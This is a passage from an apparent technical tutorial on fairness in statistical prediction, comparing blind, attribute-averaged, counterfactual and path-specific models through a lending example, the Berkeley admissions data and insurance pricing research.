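Black defendants made up 76% of the sample. Leaving race out raised their share of releases by 5.9 percentage points, and averaging it out added only another 0.9 points. At a release rate of 90%, the extra gain from averaging was 0.05 points. Yang and Dobbie nevertheless call the reduction in detention substantial. They estimate that averaging race out would have released about 3,500 more Black defendants across the city than leaving it out, with 76 more missed court dates.

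The blind model's results are much closer to the averaged model's than to the full model's. This suggests that these inputs together contain little information about race, so few proxies were available to the blind model. The difference between the blind and averaged models might be larger for a tool that also used employment, education or neighbourhood. The small loss of accuracy is unsurprising, since even the full model explained less than 5% of the variation in who missed court. Yang and Dobbie acknowledge that they had no outcomes for defendants whom judges detained, which may distort the weights.

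An American court might not be allowed to use such a model. The Constitution's Equal Protection Clause restricts how the government uses race, and courts generally apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test, to racial classifications. None of the eight criminal justice tools that Yang and Dobbie surveyed used race as an input, and they knew of nobody using either of their own algorithms.

Yang and Dobbie argue that both algorithms should be lawful. They read the Equal Protection Clause as forbidding different treatment because of race, and their algorithms give the same score to any two defendants who differ only in race. The algorithms use race in training to remove its indirect effect too, which a blind model does not do. Yang and Dobbie add that courts have not applied strict scrutiny to every official use of race, and cite census questions and police descriptions of suspects.

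The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz, whom Yang and Dobbie quote, view the procedure less favourably, saying that in a very real sense it explicitly discriminates by group membership to prevent the effects of discrimination. The disagreement is about whether training a model is part of the decision about a defendant. There was no settled precedent on this point, so Yang and Dobbie had to argue by analogy.

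### Choosing the reference distribution

For the lender, the choice of reference distribution affects the level of the scores but not their order, because the district always adds 0.20. Putting all the weight on group 0 gives predictions of 0.30 and 0.10, and putting it all on group 1 gives 0.60 and 0.40.

The choice matters more when a feature's effect differs between groups, which statisticians call an interaction. Suppose living in the district raises the default rate by 0.4 in group 1, from 0.4 to 0.8, but still by 0.2 in group 0.

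| Reference distribution | In the district | Elsewhere | Weight on the district | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All group 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Half and half | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| All group 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The lender now has to decide how much the district should count, and cannot work that out from the data. Averaging with the population shares also no longer reproduces the overall default rate, which is 0.43, while the average prediction is 0.40. The gap arises because most of group 1 live in the district, where their default rate is highest, and the averaging does not account for this.

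For an insurer, such a shortfall means premiums do not cover claims. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Multi-Task Network Approach for Calculating Discrimination-Free Insurance Prices*, use the same formula and call the result the discrimination-free price. The insurer can fit any kind of model in the first step. Lindholm and colleagues regard the population shares as the most natural reference distribution but allow others, including one that makes total premiums match expected claims. In the example above, a weight of 57.5% on group 1 would raise the average prediction to 0.43.

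Yang and Dobbie's other algorithm, "minorities-as-whites", trains the model on white defendants only and applies it to everybody. They chose white defendants because biased policing may have distorted the records of Black defendants, which would make the relation between record and behaviour more reliable among white defendants. In New York, being ten years older lowered the predicted risk of missing court by 1.2 percentage points in this model, compared with 2.6 in the model trained on both races.

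This would work in the lender's original population if the 0.3 were label bias, because using group 0 as the reference would give predictions of 0.30 and 0.10, which are the true rates. However, the choice of reference group cannot correct bias in the features. A Black defendant whose record is longer because police patrolled his neighbourhood more heavily will still get a higher score. Yang and Dobbie concede that they know of no systematic way to fix this.

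The "train then mask" algorithm in *Eliminating Latent Discrimination* also gives everyone the same value of the attribute. It trains on all the inputs, sets the attribute to 0 for everyone, and adds to the scores whichever constant makes the classifications most accurate on held-out data. The constant corrects the overall level of the scores, which would otherwise depend on the value chosen for the attribute.

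The paper judges the result by two conditions. People who differ only in the attribute must get the same score, and the model must not reverse the full model's ranking of two people in the same group. A blind model can violate the ranking condition because omitted-variable bias distorts its weights. The paper proves that if the full model is separable, train then mask satisfies both conditions and is the most accurate classifier that does. A model is separable if the other features combine into a single number, and a higher number always raises the score or always lowers it, whatever the person's group. Logistic regression without interactions between the attribute and other features is separable. If living in the district raised the risk in one group and lowered it in the other, no common ranking could agree with the full model in both groups.

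On the Adult income data, the full model classified men as high earners 17.0 percentage points more often than women. Leaving sex out reduced the gap to 16.3 points, and train then mask reduced it to 9.2, while accuracy fell only from 82.5% to 82.3%. Most of the improvement over leaving sex out came from classifying fewer men as high earners (18.8% instead of 24.3%). The share of women classified as high earners rose only from 8.0% to 9.6%. On the COMPAS data, the gap between the races was 35 points with the full model, 22 with race left out and 20 with train then mask. These results are for linear classifiers. With neural networks, which can learn interactions, train then mask still reversed 5.8% of within-group pairs on Adult and 26.4% on a German credit dataset of 1,000 people.

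The paper also explains why its method does not equalise the groups' acceptance rates. In its invented example, a college admits three of four applicants from a protected group and two of four from the other group. Yet it rejects one applicant from the protected group who has the same test score and activities as an applicant it admits from the other. The protected group has a higher admission rate despite this discrimination because its members have higher test scores. Equalising the rates would add to the discrimination, whereas controlling for group when estimating the weights counteracts it.

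Fixing the attribute at one value without such a correction can reduce accuracy. Grabowicz and colleagues show that, in a linear model, averaging over the population distribution is at least as accurate as using any single reference value. A single value shifts every prediction by the same amount, which may not be the right one. Averaging also works for attributes such as age, which have no obvious reference value.

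### When the outcome is a past decision

Banks and employers also train models to imitate their own past decisions, which may have been discriminatory. In Grabowicz and colleagues' main example, loan clerks set each applicant's interest rate as

rate = base − salary − race,

where salary is relative to other applicants' and the race term is positive for white applicants and negative for others. The clerks pay no attention to postcode. If a bank trains a model on these decisions without race, and postcode correlates with race but salary does not, the model gives postcode a weight in proportion to that correlation. The bank has then recreated redlining, the practice of denying loans and services to people because of the area they live in, although no clerk did this.

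Averaging replaces the race term with its mean, and the weight on postcode returns to zero. Grabowicz and colleagues prove this result in general. They measure a feature's influence by how much the prediction changes when the feature changes, averaged over the population distribution of the protected attribute. Averaging the predictions over the same distribution leaves the joint influence of the remaining features unchanged from the full model.

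This is desirable only if the influence was fair. Suppose salary equals skill plus a bonus for being white. The averaged model would keep salary at full weight and pass that bonus on as a lower interest rate. Grabowicz and colleagues suggest averaging twice in this case. The bank first models salary from skill and race and averages race out, then enters the corrected salary in the loan model and averages race out again. The interest rate then depends only on skill. To do this, the bank needs a measure of skill and has to decide which features discrimination has affected.

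### Missing each group's true rate

Because the averaged model ignores which group a person belongs to, its scores can be wrong for every group. The lender's averaged model gives a mean score of 0.41 in group 1, where 56% default, and 0.29 in group 0, where 14% do. It is off by 15 percentage points in each group, while the blind model is off by 9.6. Measured against the recorded rates, the mean squared error is 0.0225 for the averaged model and 0.0144 for the blind one. Changing the reference distribution cannot reverse this order, because the blind model is by definition the most accurate model that uses X alone.

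How much this matters depends on where the 0.3 comes from. If members of group 1 really default more often, a lender that sets interest rates by the averaged score will undercharge them and overcharge group 0. If the 0.3 is label bias, the averaged model overestimates everybody's risk by the same 15 percentage points and ranks all applicants correctly. Its mean squared error against the true risks is 0.0225, compared with 0.031 for the blind model and 0.045 for the full one. The case for averaging therefore depends partly on whether the records are judged to be biased.

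Averaging is not designed to meet any of the group criteria either. The lender's scores still differ by 12 points between the groups, and the insurance price mentioned earlier fails all three criteria even though it is free of proxy discrimination.

### Getting the data

The modeller has to know the attribute for the people in the training data, and the adjustment formula needs members of every group at each combination of features. If no member of group 0 lived in the district, a linear model would still make a prediction for one by extending a straight line, and a more flexible model might predict almost anything. The problem is severe when the features identify the group. Chest X-rays identify the patient's sex, for example, so the same image from a patient of the other sex usually does not exist.

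Strong proxies can also leave averaging with nothing to remove. Yang and Dobbie discuss an objection by the legal scholar Talia Gillis, who tested the method with lasso regression, a technique that drops inputs that contribute little. The lasso kept race in some random training samples and dropped it in others. When it drops race, averaging changes nothing, and the other inputs keep whatever part of race's effect they have absorbed. Yang and Dobbie reply that the modeller can remove race from the other inputs before training, though they admit that this needs more work.

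Insurers often cannot collect the attribute for all their customers, so Lindholm and colleagues designed a neural network that takes only the unprotected features as inputs. It produces a separate price for each group, and the insurer averages these prices. The network also learns to predict the attribute, so customers whose group is unknown can still be used in training. On synthetic data with complete records, it was about as accurate as an ordinary network. When the attribute was missing for some customers, it was much more accurate than an ordinary network trained only on the complete records, and its advantage grew as more of the data were missing.

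Another approach is to collect the attribute with deliberate errors. Zhang, Liu and Shi (2026) use randomised response to do this in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes*. With two groups, each person's record shows their true group with probability π and the other group otherwise, so nobody can tell from the record which group a person belongs to. A trusted third party holds these records, receives the other features and the claims from the insurer, and trains the model.

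If the third party knows π, it can correct for the errors in aggregate. If a share p of customers belong to group 1, the share recorded in group 1 is πp + (1 − π)(1 − p). With π = 0.8 and 44% recorded in group 1, for example, p must be 40%. Zhang and colleagues apply the same kind of correction to the model's training errors to estimate a separate price for each true group. This requires more data. In their bound on the model's error, the part due to random sampling grows by a factor of 1/(2π − 1) with two groups. The factor is 1.25 when π is 0.9 and 2.5 when it is 0.7, and it grows without limit as π approaches 0.5, where the records are pure noise.

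If π is unknown, the third party can estimate it from customers whose other features reveal their group with certainty, since π is the share of these customers whose group is recorded correctly. If no features reveal any customer's group with certainty, the estimate will tend to be too low. Zhang and colleagues find that underestimating π does more damage than overestimating it, especially when π is close to 0.5.

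In their simulated insurance data, smoking adds 100 to the expected claim. Being a woman adds 120, and another 200 between the ages of 20 and 40. Women make up 80% of smokers but only 30% of non-smokers. An accurate blind model would therefore charge smokers an extra 260 between the ages of 20 and 40 and an extra 160 at other ages. Under the averaged price, they would pay an extra 100 at every age.

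## Confounders and mediators in the causal graph

The lender's attribute-averaged prediction leaves a gap of 12 percentage points between the two groups. Whether that gap is a fault depends on which effect the lender is trying to isolate. Let race (A) influence where people live (X), and let both influence default (Y):

A → X, A → Y, X → Y.

If the lender wants to know how much living in the district raises the risk of default, race is a confounder because it affects both address and default, so the lender should adjust for it. If a regulator uses the same graph to study how much race affects default, address is a mediator because it lies on one of the paths from race to default, A → X → Y.

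Adjusting for race removes the association between district and default that runs through race (X ← A → Y). It leaves A → X → Y open, because that path includes the effect of address that the lender wants to keep. The remaining 12 points come through this path. If group 1 is concentrated in the district because landlords elsewhere turned their parents away, the regulator may want this path closed too. The lender could close it only by ignoring the district or treating it differently depending on the applicant's race.

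### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

Plečko and Bareinboim divide the gap in outcomes between two groups into direct, indirect and spurious effects. Let Y(a, X(a′)) be the outcome for a person who belongs to group a but has the features they would have had in group a′. The first two effects, with signs chosen so that they add up, are

direct effect = P(Y(1, X(0)) = 1) − P(Y(0, X(0)) = 1)
indirect effect = P(Y(1, X(1)) = 1) − P(Y(1, X(0)) = 1).

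The middle quantity, P(Y(1, X(0)) = 1), is the default rate group 1 would have if its members lived where group 0 lives. In the lender's population it is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.44. The direct effect is 0.44 − 0.14 = 0.30, and the indirect effect is 0.56 − 0.44 = 0.12.

A spurious effect arises when a variable that race does not cause is associated with race and affects the outcome. In Plečko and Bareinboim's graph for COMPAS, age and sex are such variables, while earlier offences are mediators. If one racial group is younger on average and young people are rearrested more often, part of the gap in rearrests is due to age. The lender's graph has no such variable, so the direct and indirect effects add up to the whole gap of 0.42.

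Whether a feature is a confounder or a mediator is often a matter of judgement. Plečko and Bareinboim give postcode as an example of a confounder, meaning that race does not influence it. In *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), Kusner, Loftus and colleagues treat neighbourhood as an effect of race because housing was historically segregated. The lender's 12 points would be spurious under the first view and indirect discrimination, or at least a candidate for it, under the second.

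The size of the total gap does not reveal its cause. Plečko and Bareinboim imagine two colleges, both of which admit men 14 percentage points more often than women. At one college, the science department admits 80% of its applicants and the arts department 10%, regardless of sex, but 70% of men apply to science compared with 50% of women. Only the other college discriminates directly, by admitting 24% of men and 10% of women in both departments.

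An average direct effect can also hide discrimination. In another of their examples, a company is 20 percentage points less likely to hire young women than young men, and 20 points less likely to hire older men than older women. With equal numbers of young and older applicants, the direct effect of sex averages to zero. An auditor would have to calculate the effect separately by age to find the discrimination.

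### Closing every path

Kusner and colleagues call a score R counterfactually fair if a person would have had the same distribution of scores as a member of another group:

P(R(a) = r | X = x, A = a) = P(R(a′) = r | X = x, A = a).

R(a′) is the score the person would receive if their group were a′ and everything influenced by group had changed accordingly. To calculate it, the modeller first uses the person's recorded features to infer the background factors in the structural causal model. The modeller then sets A to a′ and recalculates the features and the score. Since the person's address may change along with their race, a model that relies on address will usually fail the test even if it excludes race.

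A score based only on variables that A does not influence always passes. Few recorded features meet this condition, so modellers often try to estimate the background factors instead, which can require the attribute as an input. In one of Kusner and colleagues' examples, a car insurer cannot observe aggressive driving, U, which causes accidents and also makes people more likely to choose a red car. Members of one race prefer red cars too, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. In a linear version,

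X = αA + U
Y = γU + e,

where X measures the preference for red cars, Y measures accidents and e is random error. Since U = X − αA, a regression on both X and A learns γX − γαA, which equals γU. It scores people by how they drive. A regression on X alone charges members of that race more.

The lender's case is harder because race affects default directly. Suppose 20% of people would live in the district regardless of their group, 20% would live elsewhere regardless of their group, and 60% would live in the district if they were in group 1 and elsewhere if they were in group 0. These proportions match the recorded shares. The most accurate score that depends only on these types is each type's default rate averaged over the two groups, which is 0.45 for those who would always live in the district, 0.25 for those who never would, and 0.35 for the rest.

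The lender cannot observe an applicant's type, so it averages over the possibilities. A quarter of group 1's residents in the district would live there in either case, which gives a score of 0.25 × 0.45 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.375.

| Applicants | Averaged model | Counterfactual model |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1, in the district | 0.45 | 0.375 |
| Group 1, elsewhere | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Group 0, in the district | 0.45 | 0.45 |
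| Group 0, elsewhere | 0.25 | 0.325 |

The average score is 0.35 in both groups. Only the scores for the types strictly meet the definition, because averaging over types brings back some dependence on race for individuals. The lender also has to know each applicant's race and give next-door neighbours different scores. The mean squared error against the recorded default rates is 0.045, twice that of the averaged model and only slightly better than the 0.0505 from giving everybody a score of 0.35.

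Other assumptions about the types would fit the same records. One is that where people would live as members of one group is unrelated to where they would live as members of the other. Under that assumption, group 0's residents in the district would score 0.43 instead of 0.45. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions generally cannot be tested, even with experiments.

"Counterfactual Fairness" tests its method on records of 21,790 students from 163 American law schools, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades, admission test scores, race and sex. The paper assumes that race and sex influence all the grades and test scores, so its fair models cannot use any recorded feature directly. One fair model predicts grades from an estimate of each student's knowledge, treated as a hidden variable. The other uses the part of each student's earlier grades and test score that race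 and sex do not predict. The root mean squared error was 0.873 for a model with all the inputs, 0.894 for one without race and sex, 0.929 for the fair model based on knowledge, and 0.918 for the other fair model.

Kusner and colleagues then simulated what would happen if the students' race changed. The full model's predictions shifted, and the blind model's shifted somewhat less. However, the simulation relied on the same kind of causal assumptions as the fair models, so it does not test whether those assumptions are right.

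Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that causal modelling achieves little here, because any counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity, and a trivial change makes any algorithm that satisfies demographic parity counterfactually fair. On several datasets, two simple methods were fairer, more accurate and faster than three existing algorithms for counterfactual fairness. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects the equivalence. One reason to distinguish the two ideas is that, as Kusner and colleagues point out, changing everyone's group might leave the average score the same while greatly helping half of the people and harming the other half.

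### Allowing some paths

Counterfactual fairness also rules out influences of a protected attribute that many people accept. If women apply to more competitive departments, a college violates counterfactual fairness even if it treats the sexes identically within each department.

In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) treat every influence of the protected attribute on a prediction as suspect by default, but allow exceptions. They call a variable "resolving" if the attribute influences it in a way that we accept as non-discriminatory. Department choice might be one such variable. A prediction shows unresolved discrimination if the attribute can influence it along a path that contains no resolving variable.

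Their other criterion, proxy discrimination, allows every influence except those that pass through designated proxies, such as a person's name or the language they speak at home. A score R is free of proxy discrimination if P(R | do(P = p)) is the same for every value p of the proxy P.

Meeting either criterion may require an input that the modeller would expect to remove. Suppose an employer designates home language as a proxy, and speaking a minority language at home (P = 1) lowers a person's score on a written test, X, by 10 points. Home language still influences a model that uses only the test score. The employer can remove this influence by using X + 10P, which requires the proxy as an input. Dropping the proxy is enough if it does not influence any of the remaining features.

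Similarly, suppose the employer accepts education, E, as a resolving variable but not gender's remaining influence on previous salary:

X = αA + βE + N,

where N stands for everything else that affects salary. With gender as an input, the employer can use X − αA, which keeps the information about education and N. In this linear case, a model without gender has to ignore salary altogether, which also blocks the acceptable path from gender through education and salary.

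Path-specific fairness is more detailed because it classifies whole paths, rather than variables, as fair or unfair. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference On Outcomes*, define discrimination as an effect of the attribute along disallowed paths. They fit a model under a constraint that removes or limits this effect. The result describes a "fair world" that is otherwise as close as possible to the real one. However, new applicants come from the real world, so the fitted model is difficult to apply to them, as *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) explains. Nabi and Shpitser's solution is to average over the features that the attribute influences along unfair paths, but this also discards legitimate information. Chiappa's *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) keeps these features and corrects them for the unfair influence.

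Path-specific fairness can reduce to counterfactual fairness if every path counts as unfair, according to *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022). *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) emphasises that which paths are unfair depends on ethics and the setting. A modeller can remove the direct path by leaving out the attribute. If several paths are unfair, the same strategy would mean dropping every feature the attribute influences, which *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint* (2020) warns may seriously reduce accuracy.

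| Definition | Influence of race that it permits | The lender's blind and averaged models |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | None | Both fail |
| No unresolved discrimination | Through resolving variables | Both pass if the district is resolving |
| No proxy discrimination | Through anything except proxies | Both fail if the district is a proxy |
| Path-specific fairness | Along paths judged fair | Both pass if the path through the district is fair |

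None of these definitions distinguishes the blind model from the averaged one. Both scores depend only on the district, so race can influence them only through the district. Yet the gap between the groups is about 23 points in the blind model and 12 in the averaged one. To rule out omitted-variable bias, a definition would also have to limit how strongly an acceptable path affects the score. Grabowicz and colleagues do this by requiring each feature to keep the influence it had in the full model.

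### Berkeley's admissions

*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) reports that Berkeley's graduate school had 8,442 male and 4,321 female applicants in autumn 1973. The school admitted 44.2% of the men and 34.6% of the women. At the men's rate, about 415 more women would have been admitted. In 1975, Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell compared admission rates department by department and found no significant difference between the sexes. Women had tended to apply to departments that were hard to get into. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell concluded that the admissions committees had shown no pattern of discrimination.

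Comparing applicants within departments isolates the direct effect of sex only if no hidden variable affects both the choice of department and admission. The statistician William Kruskal objected that the applicant's state of residence, for example, might be such a variable. Department would then be a collider as well as a mediator (sex → department ← state), and the men and women compared within a department could differ in their state of residence.

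A hypothetical college shows how this can hide discrimination. It has 400 male and 400 female applicants, and half of each group comes from the college's own state.

| Department | Applicants | From the state | Admitted, from the state | Admitted, from elsewhere | Admitted overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 300 men | 60% | 80% | 30% | 60% |
| Easier | 100 women | 80% | 70% | 20% | 60% |
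| Harder | 100 men | 20% | 70% | 20% | 30% |
| Harder | 300 women | 40% | 60% | 10% | 30% |

Each department admits men and women at the same overall rate. But a woman is 10 percentage points less likely to be admitted than a man from the same place who applies to the same department. The overall rates are equal because a larger share of the women than of the men applying to each department come from the state, and the college favours local applicants.

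Bhadane and colleagues reanalysed the Berkeley data while allowing for a hidden variable of this kind. The direct effect is then impossible to calculate exactly, but the data still limit how large it can be. For any department d, the effect of being a woman on the chance of admission lies between

P(admitted, d | woman) + P(rejected, d | man) − 1

and

1 − P(rejected, d | woman) − P(admitted, d | man).

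In Plečko and Bareinboim's example of a college with no direct discrimination, the limits for the science department are 0.40 + 0.14 − 1 = −0.46 and 1 − 0.10 − 0.56 = 0.34. If a hidden common cause is possible, the same records are compatible with anything from a 46-point penalty for women to a 34-point advantage.

If the range for any department excluded zero, the data would show discrimination under the remaining assumptions. Bhadane and colleagues tested this with records from Berkeley's six largest departments. They drew a million sets of admission probabilities consistent with the data, and the range included zero every time. They concluded that the available data are not enough to determine whether the admissions were fair.

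The test had little chance of finding discrimination. A department's range can exclude zero only if the share of women who apply to it plus the share of men who apply to it exceeds 100%. When applicants are spread over many departments, committees could admit every man and reject every woman and still pass the test. Collecting data on the suspected common causes, such as state of residence, would be more informative.

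Auditors of algorithms still make comparisons like Bickel's. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) proposes a test of whether a ranking depends on a protected attribute after accounting for the features relevant to the task. Kruskal's objection also applies to this test if the ranking uses information the auditor lacks.

### Two graphs for the same data

Data may not reveal the right graph even when all the variables are recorded. Hardt and colleagues show this with two constructed scenarios in which A and Y each equal 1 or −1. In a lending version, Y = 1 means that a person repays.

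In one scenario, group membership (A) directly affects repayment (Y). The chance of repaying is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88%, in one group and 12% in the other. Repayment in turn affects a feature F, such as the person's financial record, and F equals Y plus random noise. The most accurate score is A + F, so the lender has to use group membership to compute it.

In the other scenario, group membership affects wealth, W, and the chance of repaying, 1/(1 + e^(−2W)), depends only on wealth. The most accurate score is W. Hardt and colleagues choose the distribution of wealth so that group, outcome and best score have the same joint distribution as before. A person with a score of 1.5 has a 95% chance of repaying in either scenario. Many people would object to the score in the first scenario and accept the one in the second, but no test based on these three variables can distinguish the two scenarios.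 Having all the features doesn't help, because W − A behaves exactly like F.

Kilbertus and colleagues used this construction in 2017 to prove that no criterion based only on the joint distribution can determine in general whether a prediction shows unresolved discrimination. The two scenarios match only because Hardt and colleagues chose the numbers carefully, and data can sometimes rule out a graph. But in the lender's data, race, address and default are all associated with one another, so every arrangement of the three arrows that avoids a loop fits equally well. The lender has to rely on outside knowledge, such as the fact that people's race is settled before they choose an address.

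A graph with the right arrows can still omit a common cause of two features. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, measured how much such an omission affects counterfactual fairness. They built a counterfactually fair model of law school grades, assuming that the unexplained parts of students' earlier grades and admission test scores are unrelated. They then supposed that these parts have a correlation p and simulated each student with a different race under the new assumption. They calculated the mean squared change in the predictions, which would be zero if the original assumption held.

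Unfairness rose quickly for small positive values of p, gradually between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then quickly again. The researchers suspect that small errors in the model caused the early jump and that numerical problems caused the late one. A second experiment, which predicted the health of staff in Britain's National Health Service from their satisfaction with their job, manager and organisation, showed a similar pattern. In both experiments, models trained with race and models trained without it appeared less fair than the counterfactual model at every level of confounding tested.

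That comparison is uneven because the researchers judged the counterfactual model by how much its predictions changed when race changed, but judged the other two by how far their predictions were from the counterfactual model's. A model could therefore appear unfair simply because it predicted differently from the counterfactual model. The experiments also tested only hidden links between features, not hidden common causes of race and a feature.

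### Whether race or sex can be a cause

The causal definitions compare what happens to people with what would have happened if their race or sex had been different. Some statisticians argue that something can be a cause only if we can describe an intervention that changes it, and it is unclear what that intervention would be for race. Changing the name on a job application, a person's skin colour or the family they were born into would have very different effects. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues that before anyone can apply counterfactual fairness, they must decide which alternative worlds to consider and what makes one close to the actual world.

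In *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, Sen and Wasow (2016) respond by dividing race into components, such as skin colour, dialect and neighbourhood, some of which researchers can vary. Kusner and colleagues similarly consider it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. For them, changing someone's race is shorthand for many specific changes, each of which may be possible even if making them all at once is not. Experiments that randomise the names on job applications change one component, the race that an employer perceives. They provide good evidence of direct discrimination by employers but do not measure the effects of growing up in a segregated neighbourhood.

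The proxies in Kilbertus and colleagues' 2017 paper partly avoid the problem, because an experimenter can change a name more easily than a person's race. VanderWeele and Robinson (2014), writing about race in epidemiology, suggest asking instead how much of a racial gap would remain after an intervention on something else. The lender could ask what would happen if group 1 lived in the district as rarely as group 0. The gap in default rates would shrink from 42 points to 30. The remaining 30 points are the direct effect calculated earlier, but the imagined change is now to address, so race is again a confounder to adjust for. The result still depends on address and default having no hidden common cause.

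Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that many of the features that causal graphs show as effects of sex are part of what makes sex a social category. The same reasoning applies to race. If living in segregated neighbourhoods is part of what it means to belong to a race in a particular society, race could not change while the neighbourhood stayed the same. Dividing the lender's 42 points into direct and indirect effects would then not measure discrimination. Society would have to decide on moral grounds what the lender owes to people in each group.

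Plečko and Bareinboim respond to the more general worry by saying that nobody intends to change a person's race and that the counterfactuals have a precise meaning within a structural causal model. This makes the calculations meaningful, but it does not answer the objection that the model may describe race wrongly.

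## Where removing the attribute and adjusting for it disagree

Besides the full, blind and averaged models, the lender could fit a fourth that satisfies demographic parity without using an applicant's race. Since 80% of group 1 but 20% of group 0 live in the district, any score that varies with the district has a different distribution in each group. The fourth model must therefore give everyone the same score, and the most accurate choice is the overall default rate, 0.35.

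| Model | Gap between the groups' average scores | Shortfall in group 1 | Squared error added to the full model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| Blind | 0.228 | 0.096 | 0.0144 |
| Averaged | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.0225 |
| Constant | 0 | 0.21 | 0.0505 |

The shortfall is the amount by which group 1's average score falls below its recorded default rate of 0.56. All four models average 0.35 over all applicants, so lowering group 1's average score raises group 0's by the same amount. Narrowing the gap between the groups by two points therefore adds one point to the shortfall. The last column is the mean squared difference from the full model's predictions. This adds to the full model's own error of 0.177, which remains because nobody can foresee individual defaults. The blind model raises the total error by 8%, the averaged model by 13% and the constant by 29%.

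The full model scores next-door neighbours of different races 30 points apart, so it does not treat them equally. The blind model scores neighbours alike but gives the district nearly twice the weight it has within each group. The averaged model corrects that weight, but its predictions are further from each group's recorded rate than the blind model's. The constant model ignores district as well as race, so the lender cannot use it to distinguish between applicants.

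"Removing race" can therefore mean removing the input, which gives the blind model, or removing every trace of race, which gives the constant. Adjusting for race falls between the two in every column.

### A price that fails all three criteria

The conflict can arise even without a term like the 0.3 that race adds to the lender's recorded default rates. In *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, Lindholm and colleagues construct a case in which the protected attribute adds nothing and the group criteria still fail.

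An insurer knows two features of each customer, X₁ and X₂. The protected attribute, A, is numeric, like age. X₁, X₂ and A are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1. X₁ and X₂ are independent of each other, and their correlations with A are 0.1 and 0.9 respectively. A customer's claim, Y, is normal with mean X₁ and variance 1 + X₂². So X₁ determines the expected claim, X₂ determines how much claims vary around it, and A has no further effect on either.

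The natural price is the expected claim, X₁. The full, blind and averaged models all produce this price, because A has no effect for X₁ to absorb.

This price violates demographic parity because X₁ correlates with A, so customers with a higher A pay slightly more on average. Lindholm and colleagues object that demographic parity would force this insurer to charge everybody the same, while a competitor whose customers happened to show no such correlation could keep using X₁.

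The first part of the objection is too strong. A price of 0.99X₁ − 0.11X₂ has no correlation with A, since 0.99 × 0.1 − 0.11 × 0.9 = 0, and for jointly normal variables zero correlation implies independence. This price satisfies demographic parity and stays very close to X₁, with a mean squared difference of 0.012. But the insurer would be charging customers according to X₂, which has no bearing on their expected claim, only because X₂ is a proxy for A.

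Equalized odds requires prices to be unrelated to A among customers with the same claim. Claims are partly luck, so two customers with the same claim may have had different expected claims, and A helps predict which was higher. A also indicates, through X₂, how much luck affected their claims. The variance of the price is about 0.60 among all customers with a claim of 0, but only a little over 0.5 among those who also have A = 0, because their claims are less noisy and therefore more informative about X₁.

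Predictive parity, a stricter criterion than calibration by group, requires customers who pay the same price to have the same distribution of claims, whatever their A. Here their average claims match, but the spread differs. Among customers with a price of 0, claims have a variance of 1.18 if A is 0 and 4.49 if A is 2, because the price leaves out X₂ and A carries some information about it. This failure could matter if the insurer added a charge for uncertainty, since customers with extreme values of A would pay more. The failure cannot arise with a yes-or-no outcome such as default, where the expected value determines the whole distribution.

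Lindholm and colleagues conclude that the three criteria would exclude a huge class of reasonable prices, and that the excluded prices would differ between companies. They do not think the criteria offer a quick fix for proxy discrimination. They also note that the European Commission's guidelines on sex discrimination in insurance allow insurers to use a feature like X₁.

### Separate objectives for prices and groups

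The example counts against the group criteria only as tests for proxy discrimination. A regulator may have another aim, such as limiting how much more one group pays than another, whatever the reason. In *What is fair?*, the same four researchers (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2024) later treated group fairness and proxy discrimination as qualitatively different. They also called it ambiguous whether an insurer still avoids discrimination if it achieves demographic parity by adjusting prices according to the customer's protected attribute.

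Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026), in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, treat accuracy and group effects as separate objectives and study the trade-off between them. In their framework, an insurer sorts customers into classes, sets a price for each class by combining its members' risks, and may then shift money between classes.

The lender's models fit this description if we treat scores as prices. All three models without race can use the same two classes, the district and elsewhere. The blind model scores each class at its average, 0.54 in the district and 0.16 elsewhere. The averaged model lowers the district's score by 9 points and raises the score elsewhere by 9, and the constant does the same with 19 points. The square of each shift is added to the blind model's added error of 0.0144, which gives 0.0144 + 0.09² = 0.0225 for the averaged model and 0.0144 +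 0.19² = 0.0505 for the constant.

A transfer in the other direction can make each group's average price equal its recorded average. Adding 16 points to the district's price and taking 16 off elsewhere gives prices of 0.70 in the district and 0 elsewhere, so group 1 pays 0.56 on average and group 0 pays 0.14. The added error is then 0.04. A fifth of applicants pay a price 40 points from their own risk, so accurate group averages are poor evidence that individual prices are accurate.

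For fixed classes, Hansen and colleagues determine which average changes for each group an insurer can achieve by such transfers, and the smallest loss of accuracy that each change requires. They also measure how much the mix of protected groups varies between classes. Two sets of classes can have the same value on this measure but require very different losses of accuracy for the same change, so a regulator cannot infer the loss from the measure alone.

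Their framework also addresses the complaint that parity treats competitors differently. A regulator can assess the group criteria on a reference population, such as everybody who might buy the insurance, instead of on each company's own customers. Both insurers in the earlier example would then face the same standard. But a company that met it could still charge different groups of its own customers different average prices.

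### When the models agree

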